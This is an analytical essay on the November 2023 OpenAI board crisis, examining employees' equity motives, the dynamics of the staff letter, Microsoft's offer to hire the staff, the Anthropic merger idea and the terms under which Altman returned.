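Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading the pending $86 billion tender offer for employees' units. South China Morning Post reported that Thrive had not yet wired the money but still planned to go ahead, on the assumption that Altman would return. The deal was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) called it "as good as dead" without him.

The sums were large for an individual employee. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, which relays Business Insider's interviews with staff, gives a typical starting salary of $300,000 and an equity package of $2 million over four years. An employee 18 months into such a package would own $750,000 of it on paper. Early in 2023, investors had bought shares at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion. If units rose in line with the company's valuation, a $2 million grant from that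 time would have been worth about $6 million at Thrive's price.

Other opportunities to sell were also being lost. The week before the dismissal, sellers had offered blocks of OpenAI shares privately at valuations above $100 billion, and that market disappeared on the Friday. OpenAI had planned another sale, for early investors, in early 2024. Some investors were considering writing their holdings down to zero, which seemed designed to put pressure on the directors but would have alarmed employees too.

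The financial motive closely fits the staff's behaviour. Signing improved the chance that the sale would happen, but leaving for Microsoft would have cancelled it. An employee who cared mainly about the money should therefore have signed and hoped never to go, which is roughly what some later described. A current employee told Business Insider that no one wanted to work at Microsoft, which this employee considered the slowest of the big technology companies. Another source called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", as quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). However, these were a few anonymous people speaking after the staff had won, when there was no risk in saying they had never meant to leave.

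After Altman's return, OpenAI gave employees an extra month to decide whether to take part in the sale, which closed in early 2024 at a valuation of about $80 billion.

Some employees who held equity did not sign, so money cannot have been decisive for everyone. These employees were concentrated in one part of the company.

### Pressure from colleagues

Many of the people missing from the last leaked list worked on or near the Superalignment team, which Sutskever and Jan Leike led and which studied how to keep control of AI systems far more capable than people. When the count stood at 702, or 91% of the company, Leike had not signed. Nine of the people who wrote a recent OpenAI interpretability paper still worked there, and only five of them had signed. That is a small sample, and some employees may have been offline, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that safety researchers saw the letter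 differently.

They did not necessarily support the directors. Leike posted publicly that the board should resign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the team, did not sign. He said in a 2024 interview that he agreed the directors should go, but objected that the letter did not require the new board to be independent. The signers had asked for two "lead independent directors" but had not said who else would sit on the board, so his worry had some basis.

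Aschenbrenner also said there was pressure to sign, and Business Insider heard the same from other employees. Colleagues could see who had signed, and once the lists leaked, anyone with a staff directory could work out who had not. If Altman came back, he would also know who had not signed. Because management had a say in who could join future share sales, employees had a financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

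It is harder to establish whether anyone suffered for abstaining. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024, reportedly for leaking. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he told the interviewer that the company had cited his security complaints to the board and a document he had shared as reasons, and had questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company". None of this connects his dismissal to the letter, although an abstainer might have feared being questioned about loyalty.

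People who held back on that Monday were nearly six times as likely to leave OpenAI within a year as those who signed first. By late September 2024, at least 24 of the first 505 signers had left (4.8%), as had at least 13 of the next 197 (6.6%). Among the remaining 68 or so, who signed after the last leak or never signed, at least 19 had left (28%). Retaliation could explain this pattern, but so could ordinary disagreement, and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in 2024, which gave many of these people another reason to go. The figures mainly suggest that the order of signing reflected real differences in how people felt about the company.

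### How signatures bring in more signatures

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of crowds in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins them. Someone with a threshold of zero acts without waiting for anyone. The outcome depends on how the thresholds are spread across the crowd, and a tiny change in one person's threshold can decide whether everybody acts or almost nobody does.

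To see how this could work for a letter, suppose a company has ten employees whose private views of the letter range from +10 (most in favour) to −8 (most opposed), in steps of two. Five are in favour, one is indifferent and four are against. Signing alone is risky because the board could easily dismiss one rebel, so the risk of signing starts at 9 points and falls by one with every signature. The risk of abstaining starts at zero and rises by one with every signature, because the people who have not signed become more conspicuous. An employee signs if their private view plus the risk of abstaining is greater than the risk of signing.

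| Signatures so far | Private view of the next employee | Risk of abstaining | Risk of signing | Signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | 0 | 9 | Yes (10 > 9) |
| 1 | +8 | 1 | 8 | Yes (9 > 8) |
| 4 | +2 | 4 | 5 | Yes (6 > 5) |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | Yes (5 > 4) |
| 6 | −2 | 6 | 3 | Yes (4 > 3) |
| 9 | −8 | 9 | 0 | Yes (1 > 0) |

All ten employees sign, although only five of them like the letter. If the second employee's view were +6 instead of +8, that employee would compare 7 with 8 after the first signature and decline. Nobody else is keener, so the letter would stop at one name. Five employees would still support it, but an observer would see almost no support.

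The last four employees do what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, in which people under social pressure publicly express a different preference from the one they hold in private. Kuran used the idea to explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months. Many citizens had hidden their opposition, and each protest made it safer for others to reveal theirs.

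OpenAI's staff started with advantages that the staff of the ten-person company lack. They had seen their colleagues' posts on Saturday and Sunday, so they already knew there was support. Murati, who had been running the company until the previous evening, signed first, so it was hard to imagine the board punishing those who followed. As Toner pointed out, Murati's choice could change what everyone else did. Sutskever, one of the directors behind the dismissal, also signed, which showed that he no longer defended it.

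At OpenAI, abstaining also carried a financial risk, because anyone who stayed after a mass departure would hold nearly worthless units. Each new signature made a mass departure look more likely, so even an employee who didn't care what colleagues thought had more reason to sign at noon than at dawn.

### What 97% support means

The model proves only that nearly everyone can sign without nearly everyone agreeing. It does not show that this happened at OpenAI, and nobody ran a secret ballot that would settle it. The order of the signatures helps a little. About two thirds of the staff had signed by the first leak, within hours and mostly overnight, when the directors still held firm and a signer could not know how the week would end. Those signatures are fairly good evidence of real support, even allowing for the influence of Murati's example and the weekend's posts. The last third of signatures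 are weaker evidence, because by then it was unusual to abstain. The timing is imprecise, because the overloaded document delayed some people who wanted to sign earlier.

The staff who signed also held different opinions. The view that the directors should go was probably the most widely shared, since even Leike and Aschenbrenner, who held back, wanted them to resign. Fewer had confidence in Altman. Murati and Sutskever signed for his return although they believed he had deceived people, and others signed to protect their equity. Probably fewer still were willing to work at Microsoft, but the directors gave way before anyone had to act on that part of the letter, so it is unknown how many of the 747 would have gone.

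## What did Microsoft's offer to hire everyone change?

The signers of the staff letter threatened to leave for Microsoft, so the strength of their threat depended partly on what Microsoft would give them. Messages and testimony from Musk's lawsuit show that the offer grew over four days. Microsoft did not publicly promise to match everyone's pay until Tuesday 21 November, a day after nearly all the staff had signed.

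### What Microsoft promised, and when

At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman to ask if he was free to talk, and Altman replied that he was on a call with the board. "Call when done," Nadella wrote. "I have one idea." GeekWire, which found the messages among the court exhibits, reports that at 8:25 that evening Nadella sent Altman a detailed plan from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and most senior lawyer. Microsoft had drawn up the papers for a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence, and could file them in Washington State as soon as the office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman answered "kk".

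Late on Sunday 19 November, after the board had chosen Shear, Nadella announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. He did not say how many colleagues he meant or what he would pay them. He also said he looked forward to working with Shear and OpenAI's new leadership, so Microsoft had not publicly broken with the board. Altman wrote two days later that he had decided on Sunday evening to join Microsoft.

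The promise of jobs for everyone first appeared in the staff letter, whose signers said Microsoft had assured them of it. They did not say who had assured them or what the jobs would pay. Murati evidently thought the staff needed to hear more from Microsoft itself. According to the messages Field describes, she asked Nadella on Monday morning to make a public statement soon that would bring the team together.

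Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, made the fullest promise on Tuesday. He said publicly that if OpenAI did not take Altman back, Microsoft would hire every employee who resigned and match their compensation, according to Siegler's *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, which draws on reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet. OpenAI rehired Altman that night.

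Microsoft's offer probably did not legally bind it to hire the staff. Siegler reports that Nadella had offers drawn up for Altman and Brockman, but the released messages about everyone else concern plans and costs, not signed contracts. If Microsoft had gone back on Scott's statement, an engineer who had resigned because of it might have had a legal claim, since courts sometimes enforce a promise that another person has reasonably relied on. But the engineer would have had to sue one of the world's largest companies. In practice, the staff were relying on Microsoft still wanting to hire them.

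### The $25 billion estimate

Most of what senior OpenAI employees stood to lose was in their equity units, so Microsoft would have to replace those units to match their compensation. On Monday Lightcap texted Altman and Nadella an estimate of the cost, which was $25 billion without Sutskever, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units. Lightcap was still an OpenAI executive when he sent this estimate to Microsoft, the company's largest investor.

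GeekWire attributes the calculation to Microsoft and reports that Nadella confirmed the $25 billion in a deposition. Both accounts can be right if Microsoft adopted Lightcap's figure. GeekWire says the $25 billion would have matched employees' compensation and unvested equity, while Lightcap's text refers to equity in general and counts Sutskever's vested units. The estimate probably included everyone's vested units, because these too would have lost most of their value if the staff left OpenAI.

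Divided equally among 770 employees, $25 billion is about $32 million each. It is about 29% of the $86 billion valuation in the pending share sale. Siegler instead compares it with a $29 billion valuation from earlier in 2023, which would give employees 86% of the company. That cannot be right if Microsoft was entitled to 49% of the profits, as Musk's lawyers wrote in a filing quoted by Heath. A 29% share is plausible, though rights to capped profits do not correspond exactly to percentages of a company.

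The average of $32 million is a poor measure of what a typical employee held. Sutskever's vested units alone were worth $4 billion, more than 120 times the average. The $4 billion valuation came out in January 2026 with Lightcap's texts (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup*). A typical grant from early 2023 might have been worth about $6 million at the new price, and someone hired that autumn would have held much less.

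Suppose, for illustration, that 600 of the 770 employees held $6 million each, or $3.6 billion in total. The other 170 would have held $21.4 billion, or about $126 million each. In that case, Microsoft could have matched most signers' holdings for a small part of the total. Most of the money would have gone to people who had joined early, many of them the senior researchers Microsoft most wanted.

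Microsoft could afford either figure. Fortune (2023) calculated that its market value had risen by $63 billion between Friday's close and Monday, to about $2.82 trillion. The $25 billion was less than 1% of that total. A company cannot spend its market value, but Microsoft could have paid much of the bill in its own shares, at little cost to existing shareholders.

### How matched equity changes an employee's choice

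An outside option is what a person would get by leaving their current arrangement. A hypothetical example shows why the terms of Microsoft's offer mattered so much. The numbers in it reflect both the money and how much the employee likes the job.

A hypothetical engineer has units that will be worth $6 million if Altman returns and the share sale goes ahead. If the board refuses to reinstate him, the engineer can stay under the new chief executive or leave. The units will be worth $3 million if most colleagues stay, but almost nothing if most of them leave. An ordinary new employer would offer a grant worth $1 million. Microsoft's offer matches the full $6 million, but is worth $5 million to the engineer, who would rather not work there.

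| The engineer's choice if the board holds out | Most colleagues stay | Most colleagues leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stay under the new chief executive | $3 million | $0.5 million |
| Leave without matched equity | $1 million | $1 million |
| Leave with matched equity | $5 million | $5 million |

Without matched equity, the engineer should do whatever most colleagues do. Staying is better if they stay ($3 million against $1 million), and leaving is better if they leave ($1 million against $0.5 million). Economists call this a coordination problem, because the staff could settle on either outcome and nobody wants to be the only one to resign. A board facing a threat of mass resignation could reasonably wait, hoping that people would calm down and go back to work.

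With matched equity, the engineer does better by leaving no matter what the others do, so the threat to leave is now credible. The engineer would still prefer Altman's return, which is worth $6 million, to a $5 million job at Microsoft. This fits with employees telling Business Insider that they didn't want to work at Microsoft. They got the outcome they preferred, and in February 2024 they could sell units at a valuation of $86 billion, according to Sherwood News, or $80 billion, according to other reports.

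The model does not explain the letter very well. When most people signed, Microsoft had not publicly promised to hire everyone or match their pay. Some signers may have assumed that it would match their equity, or heard so from an executive, but others must have signed without knowing. They gave up far less by signing than they would have by resigning, so they did not need to know yet. Matched equity mattered more to whether they would have moved to Microsoft if the board had refused.

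The offer also mattered more to senior employees than to recent hires. A recent hire with few units had little for Microsoft to replace and might have found a comparable job elsewhere. A senior researcher with tens of millions of dollars in units would have had trouble finding any other employer to cover the loss. So before the offer, the people OpenAI most needed also had the most financial reason to stay, if they thought the company would survive.

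### What the offer took away from the directors

Toner had told the executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with the charity's mission. If the directors really preferred a ruined OpenAI to one run by Altman, even the certainty of a mass resignation gave them no reason to give in.

Microsoft's offer meant that Altman could rebuild the same team inside a for-profit company, where the charity that controlled OpenAI would have no power over him. The staff might otherwise have scattered among several laboratories and start-ups, and much of OpenAI's work might have stopped for a time.

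A second hypothetical example separates this effect from the credibility of the threat. Suppose the directors give 100 points to an OpenAI that keeps its staff under a new chief executive, 50 to a collapse that scatters the staff, 40 to Altman's return on terms they have negotiated, and 0 to the whole team moving to Microsoft. The table shows the expected value of holding out.

| Chance that the staff leave | If they would scatter | If they would move to Microsoft |
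|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85 | 70 |
| 80% | 60 | 20 |

The directors should make a deal only when holding out is worth less than 40 points, which happens only if the staff are likely to leave and would go to Microsoft together. If the staff are likely to leave but would scatter, holding out is worth 60 points, with 20 from the chance that they stay and 40 from the chance that they go.

The result depends on how bad the directors think a collapse would be. If they gave a scattered OpenAI only 20 points, holding out at an 80% risk would be worth 36, and they should give way even without Microsoft's offer. So the offer's importance depends on whether the directors mainly feared that OpenAI would fail or that Altman would carry on its work somewhere they could not supervise him.

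### What the directors' side said

Toner's testimony at the 2026 trial supports both effects. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that she said the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the charity's mission. She also said that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back.

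Toner gave this evidence more than two years later, and a former director has some reason to blame a retreat on a powerful outsider rather than the board's own mistakes. But a message from that weekend supports her account. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the directors the employees' letter. Murati answered that it "wouldn't matter". She thought the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want Altman's "hand on agi". If Murati was right, resignations alone would not have moved them, but the prospect of Altman building AGI at Microsoft might have.

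Murati may have exaggerated the directors' views, since she was reporting them during an argument to someone they had just dismissed. The directors had other reasons to fear a collapse, because OpenAI had customers and a charity to fund, and Sutskever, at least, cared very much whether the company survived.

The timing fits the model only loosely. The directors were still holding out on Monday evening, after Nadella's announcement. Perhaps they doubted that Microsoft would hire everyone or replace employees' equity. Scott's promise on Tuesday removed some of that doubt, and the directors agreed to a deal the same day. However, Altman had already told Nadella and Scott that morning that he had a "positive update, ish", so the talks may have been moving towards a deal before the promise could have had any effect.

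The Microsoft option may also have affected the negotiations before it was announced, so the days before and after the announcement shouldn't be sharply separated. On Sunday, Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected a board arrangement that D'Angelo was trying to get the others to accept. He said they had also told D'Angelo that they needed to start preparing for "plan b". If D'Angelo, a director, knew what plan B was, he was negotiating with the Microsoft option in mind before the public heard of it.

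### Why Nadella made it

Nadella gave several reasons for the offer under oath, mostly about competition. In his deposition he said that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing" in "a world of bad choices", and that the worst outcome would have been for them to join Microsoft's competitors. At the trial he said he had not wanted them to start a separate company or get "picked off by these recruiters". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* adds that he wanted "to hang on to the band" and was worried about Google and Musk's company xAI.

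Microsoft's finances make his stated preference believable. A January 2023 memo to its board projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Hiring the staff would have cost Microsoft about $25 billion and probably much of that return, because little of OpenAI would have been left to earn it. Reinstating Altman would have cost Microsoft almost nothing and preserved the investment. But if the staff were going to leave anyway, the investment was already in danger, and Microsoft was better off hiring them than letting Google do so.

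Microsoft's promise of jobs made the employees' threat to leave more believable because they had somewhere to go. The threat also made the promise more believable, since Microsoft had reason to hire them only if they were leaving. Neither Microsoft nor the employees wanted to go through with it. The directors might have exploited this by refusing the employees' demands and waiting to see who resigned first, but they would have lost the company if the employees had left.

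Nadella also had to consider Microsoft's share price. When OpenAI's board refused on Sunday to take Altman back, Microsoft faced what Fortune (2023) called "a potentially calamitous market open". Nadella announced the hires before trading began on Monday, which gave investors a reason to think that Microsoft would keep the people it depended on, and they pushed its shares to a record high.

One of his explanations is harder to accept. He testified that he wanted to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees", because a mass departure would be bad for both companies. But an offer to hire those employees weakens the board's control over them, unless he meant that the board could regain control by giving them the chief executive they were demanding.

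Nadella was also angry at the directors. He thought one of them should have called him before they dismissed Altman, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and partner. They never gave him specific reasons for the dismissal, and he suspected jealousy or miscommunication. "It's sort of 'amateur city' as far as I'm concerned," he told the court. His complaint about how the directors had treated a partner was fair, but it has no bearing on whether their accusations were true. Like the staff, he had seen none of the evidence.

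McCauley testified that Nadella seemed interested in bringing back the old leadership, while Nadella denied having demanded it, according to People Matters. Both can be true. Nadella wanted Altman reinstated, and he didn't have to demand it, because giving the staff somewhere to go made it much harder for the directors to refuse. If Altman's message about D'Angelo is accurate, Nadella also took a direct part in turning down the board's terms. Musk's lawyers alleged that Microsoft had helped to engineer a "coup". The messages show Microsoft reacting quickly to a dismissal that surprised it, which is not evidence of a plan made beforehand.

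### Could Microsoft really have absorbed the staff?

Microsoft was a good destination for OpenAI's staff because they could have continued much of the same work there. It already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models. On the day of the dismissal, Nadella had assured customers that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" under its agreement with OpenAI. A researcher who moved to Google would have had to leave OpenAI's models behind. California law also made moving to Microsoft easier, because it voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

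The offer still faced serious obstacles. OpenAI's other investors would have lost the value of their holdings to a subsidiary of Microsoft, the largest investor. Siegler thinks Microsoft would probably have paid them something to avoid lawsuits, and puts the full cost at $30 billion to $35 billion. He also suspects that Nadella preferred reinstatement partly because he was worried about regulators. The charity might have sued as well. Altman was already anxious about this on Sunday night, when he asked Murati whether the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him.

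Microsoft might have found it harder to keep the staff than to hire them, because once their OpenAI equity had become Microsoft shares, they could have sold it and left more easily than before. Four months later Microsoft hired much of the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI company, in a deal worth about $650 million, so it was willing to take over a laboratory this way. OpenAI would have cost roughly 40 times as much. Microsoft could probably have taken in most of the researchers within weeks, but it is much less certain that all 770 employees would have come or stayed long.

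### Could the staff have won without it?

The revolt began on Friday, when the first employees resigned, before Nadella had texted Altman about his idea. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. His account is second-hand and reflects what people said in the first shock, but it makes it unlikely that Microsoft's money caused the anger.

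The best researchers had good options outside OpenAI even without Microsoft. Leaders at Google and Meta also called Altman and Brockman, Siegler reports. In her Monday message to Nadella, Murati said it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. Altman could also have started a new company, which was one of Nadella's fears.

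Those options were worse for the staff as a whole. A rival laboratory would have wanted OpenAI's researchers more than its salespeople. A start-up would have needed time to raise money and find computing power. Without a single destination, employees would have faced the coordination problem in the first example, and some would probably have waited to see what others did. The exodus would likely have been smaller and slower, led by senior researchers.

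That might still have been enough, because the people who had built GPT-4 were harder to replace than the sales team, and losing a few dozen of those builders could have crippled OpenAI. The directors had also shown some willingness to compromise before the public offer. On Sunday night, Altman asked Murati why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He may have read too much into the talks, though, and the directors may already have known that Microsoft was preparing an alternative.

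Whether a smaller exodus would have been enough depends on how the directors felt about OpenAI collapsing. If Murati described them accurately, they could have accepted losing most of the staff, and Microsoft's offer was probably decisive. If they were more afraid of destroying OpenAI than she believed, the offer mainly made them give in sooner and on worse terms. Toner's statement that the offer changed the directors' view of the mission supports the first interpretation, but she was only one of the three outside directors whom the staff had to persuade.

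The staff's chances would have been much worse if Microsoft had backed the new chief executive. In his Sunday statement, Nadella had promised to work with Shear. He could have assured OpenAI that Microsoft would keep supplying money and computing power, without offering to hire its staff. Many researchers would still have left, perhaps to join Altman in a new company. But those who stayed would have had some reason to think their units would keep their value, and Microsoft could have kept the company running while the directors hired replacements.

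## Why did the directors give way, and who chose their successors?

By the evening of Monday 20 November, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The nonprofit board still had every legal power it had used the previous week, and nobody outside it could vote a director out. The directors could keep Shear as chief executive and see how many signers actually left, let the company break up, or negotiate. Over the weekend they had also discussed a merger with Anthropic, but that was probably no longer possible by the time the letter circulated.

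Keeping Shear was legally the easiest choice because it needed no further vote. Four directors remained, and if the majority rule in the 2016 bylaws still applied, any new decision needed three of them. Sutskever now wanted Altman back, but even if D'Angelo had joined him, Toner and McCauley could have kept Shear in charge by voting against. At least one of those two must therefore have agreed to the settlement.

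Shear also needed employees to run the models. The directors had relied on Murati to win the employees' support and had no plan for replacing them if they left.

### The approach to Anthropic

A merger with Anthropic would have given OpenAI new leaders and some experienced researchers at once. In his 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that Toner told the other directors about the idea on a board call, and that a second call followed with Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, its president. He recalled that they were excited but raised practical obstacles, which ended the discussion. He did not know what the obstacles were.

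Toner disputed part of this account in a post reproduced in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. She wrote that she had not made the call happen, and that Sutskever was wrong to remember the other directors as supporting a merger. Sutskever testified that he remembered Toner as the most supportive director, but didn't know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Marketing AI Institute wrongly reports that he named her as the person who suggested the merger.

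Her later testimony narrows the disagreement. According to Field and Lopatto (2026), she confirmed that the board had discussed both a merger and making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, and called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever, who hated the idea, may have mistaken willingness to consider it for support. The only description of Anthropic's attitude comes from him.

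OpenAI's lawyer hinted at another motive when she asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and its link to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's part in this. The connection is indirect and does not show who called whom, but it would have given angry employees one more reason to distrust a merger.

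The directors could have defended the idea by citing OpenAI's Charter, in which the charity promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023, so the promise did not strictly apply, but it shows that OpenAI's founders had not considered the company's independence essential.

The practical difficulties were probably too great anyway. Under the 2019 agreement Microsoft could veto a merger, and it had little reason to hand its investment to a rival whose backers included Amazon and Google. Many employees would have objected too. The Information reported that both Amodeis had left senior posts at OpenAI in 2020 after disagreements about how to run an AI company. Sutskever also opposed the merger. Asked why in 2025, he said only, "I just didn't want to." In his memo to the board he had criticised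 Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's conditions, which included running all of OpenAI's research and having Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have refused outright.

### Could destroying the company serve the mission?

Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission hurt her more than anything else she said that week. The staff quoted it in their letter as proof that the directors could not be trusted with OpenAI. She and Sutskever remember the conversation differently.

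According to Sutskever, the executives said OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replied to the effect that this would be consistent with the mission. He thought her actual words were even more direct. He could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which she would be right, but at that moment his own answer was "definitely" no.

Toner told The Wall Street Journal that an OpenAI lawyer had warned her that the dismissal might bring the company down (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She said the lawyer told her that if it did, and she had not resigned immediately, she would be in breach of her fiduciary duties. Toner called this an intimidation tactic. In The Decoder's paraphrase (*The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI*), she answered that the mission did not by definition require the for-profit arm.

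Both accounts can be accurate if the lawyer was at the meeting with the executives. The remark sounds indifferent to 770 people's jobs if Toner was replying to a forecast of ruin, but if she was replying to a legal threat, she may have been explaining her duty without wanting the company ruined. She told the Journal that the directors had dismissed Altman to strengthen OpenAI, and she wrote on X that they had not wanted to slow its work down.

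What she said is sound as a statement about charities. According to Piedmont Exedra's summary of his testimony at the 2026 trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained the principle. A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors owe care and loyalty to its mission, and they may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing that mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he assumed their version of the facts was true, but this part of his evidence is ordinary nonprofit law.

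Suppose a charity that exists to keep rivers clean owns a water-testing company. The company's fees pay for the charity's work, so the directors should normally want it to prosper. But if the company begins to falsify its results, the directors may do more for the rivers by closing it than by keeping it open. A lawyer who tells them they must save the company whatever it does has mistaken a means of keeping rivers clean for the charity's purpose.

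This shows only that closing the company can be consistent with a charity's purpose. The directors would still have to show that closure was the better choice in this case, and they would have to take care over it because the company is a valuable asset that belongs to the charity. The weaker part of Toner's position was the practical judgment it required, not the statement her critics often treated as absurd. She had to believe that the world would be safer, or at least no worse, if OpenAI collapsed than if Altman ran it.

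Microsoft's offer made this much harder to believe. It was as if every chemist in the river example would move the next morning to a chemical manufacturer that already had copies of the testing methods and would continue the same business. The charity would lose its income and its authority over the testers, with no benefit to the rivers.

OpenAI's directors faced a similar prospect if the staff followed Altman to Microsoft. Altman would have answered to Microsoft's management, and through it to a board with duties to shareholders. The charity would have kept its name, its contracts and its copies of the models, but would have had few people to use them. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, but that would not have protected the charity if the same researchers had built AGI as Microsoft employees. Microsoft would not have needed a licence for technology it developed itself.

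Microsoft also would not have had to stop serving customers in the meantime. It supplied the computing power for OpenAI's models, sold access to them, and built products with them, such as its AI assistant, Copilot. Nadella told an interviewer that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He explained in court that he was answering people who feared that everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared.

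A director could still have argued for holding out, because the move to Microsoft would have delayed Altman's team by months, some researchers would have gone elsewhere, and Microsoft's management might have supervised Altman more strictly than OpenAI's part-time directors had. But none of this would have preserved the charity's own oversight, which the directors said they had dismissed Altman to protect.

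### Why the directors settled

McCauley said at the trial that the board reversed its decision because the staff began to side with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the old arrangement, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Toner gave the same two causes in more detail and said that Microsoft's offer had changed the directors' thinking about the mission. Neither said she had come to doubt the case against Altman.

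Sutskever had a more personal reason for giving way. "I felt like I put my life into it," he said of OpenAI in court, "and I didn't want it to be destroyed." WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes this testimony and reports that he blamed his colleagues for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good". He still defended the reason for dismissing Altman, saying that a company cannot reach any grand goal if its executives lack correct information.

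Altman also had something to lose. He testified that he had been tempted to go to Microsoft, where he could have done pure research, made "a ton of money" and had a much easier life. But he would have left behind a company he had spent years building and was now watching "be destroyed". He discussed coming back in calls with directors and was willing to return under changed conditions, though he was still very angry, according to Lopatto and Field (2026). He was also unsure he would win. When he asked Murati during that period whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad," Fortune reported from the trial.

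A deal was therefore possible. Altman needed the directors' agreement to get the company intact, with its customers, contracts and models, and he was the only person who could bring back a staff willing to work for the charity's subsidiary. By Tuesday the employees had more leverage than the board, but the board's formal control still gave it some bargaining power.

In her 2024 podcast interview, Toner complained that employees had heard of only two possible outcomes: Altman would return with complete control and a new board of his choosing, or OpenAI would be destroyed. The settlement supports her complaint, because it was neither of these. But the directors contributed to the misunderstanding by never publicly describing a third outcome that staff could support.

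### What each side conceded

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle that met most of the staff's demands. Some exceptions affected how the company would be run.

| Issue | Demand in the staff letter | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Reinstate him | Chief executive again, but not a director |
| Brockman | Reinstate him | Back at the company, but not a director |
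| Existing directors | All resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left; D'Angelo stayed |
| New directors | Two lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor, as chairman, and Larry Summers |
| Investigation | None requested | An independent review of the dismissal |

The old directors abandoned their decision to fire Altman. He returned before anyone had investigated their accusations, and of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

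Despite the celebrations at OpenAI's office, Altman returned with less power over the board. Before his dismissal, he and Brockman had needed only one more director's vote to block any decision, but now neither of them had a vote. The board had three members, all outsiders, and any two could dismiss him again. One of them, D'Angelo, had voted for the first dismissal. Altman had suggested in April that D'Angelo leave the board, but now had to accept him as a member.

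Keeping D'Angelo also preserved some of the old board's knowledge. He had heard the complaints from Sutskever and Murati, seen the screenshots, and been the first to raise questions about the startup fund. Without him, the new directors would have depended on Altman's account and whatever papers their predecessors left.

The value of the promised investigation was harder to judge when the deal was made. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed Sutskever among others, and its review ended with Altman still in his post. Sutskever said in 2025 that he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence, but that he had been too far removed to judge the integrity of the inquiry. Taylor and Summers had the advantage of having played no part in the events under investigation. But they had joined the board under a deal meant to bring Altman back, and a finding that he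 had to leave would have reopened the crisis they were appointed to end.

Taylor and Summers also had influence beyond their two votes, because directors elected their successors under the 2016 bylaws. Robison quotes Taylor saying that the three men would work on "building out a qualified and diverse board". Whoever picked the first three would therefore indirectly shape every later board.

### Vetting the new directors

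Altman was discussing those names with Microsoft while he negotiated. On 21 November he, Nadella, Scott and Smith texted about who might join the board. The court first released the texts with the names blacked out. After Nadella testified on 11 May 2026, GeekWire published many of the names from a newly unredacted version.

Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a video games industry veteran, but Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

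That is an ordinary concern for an investor, since directors see confidential plans, but it is a strange test for a charity's board. A director with links to Google might have been well placed to ask whether OpenAI depended too heavily on Microsoft. Links to Microsoft's own businesses do not seem to have counted against anyone. Smith proposed Leslie Kilgore, a former Netflix executive, and Scott approved, noting that she had been on the board of LinkedIn, which Microsoft now owns. Scott's longer list included LinkedIn's former chief executive, Jeff Weiner. Scott also offered to leave Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, though he added that he was "not really serious", and Nadella gave the message a thumbs-down.

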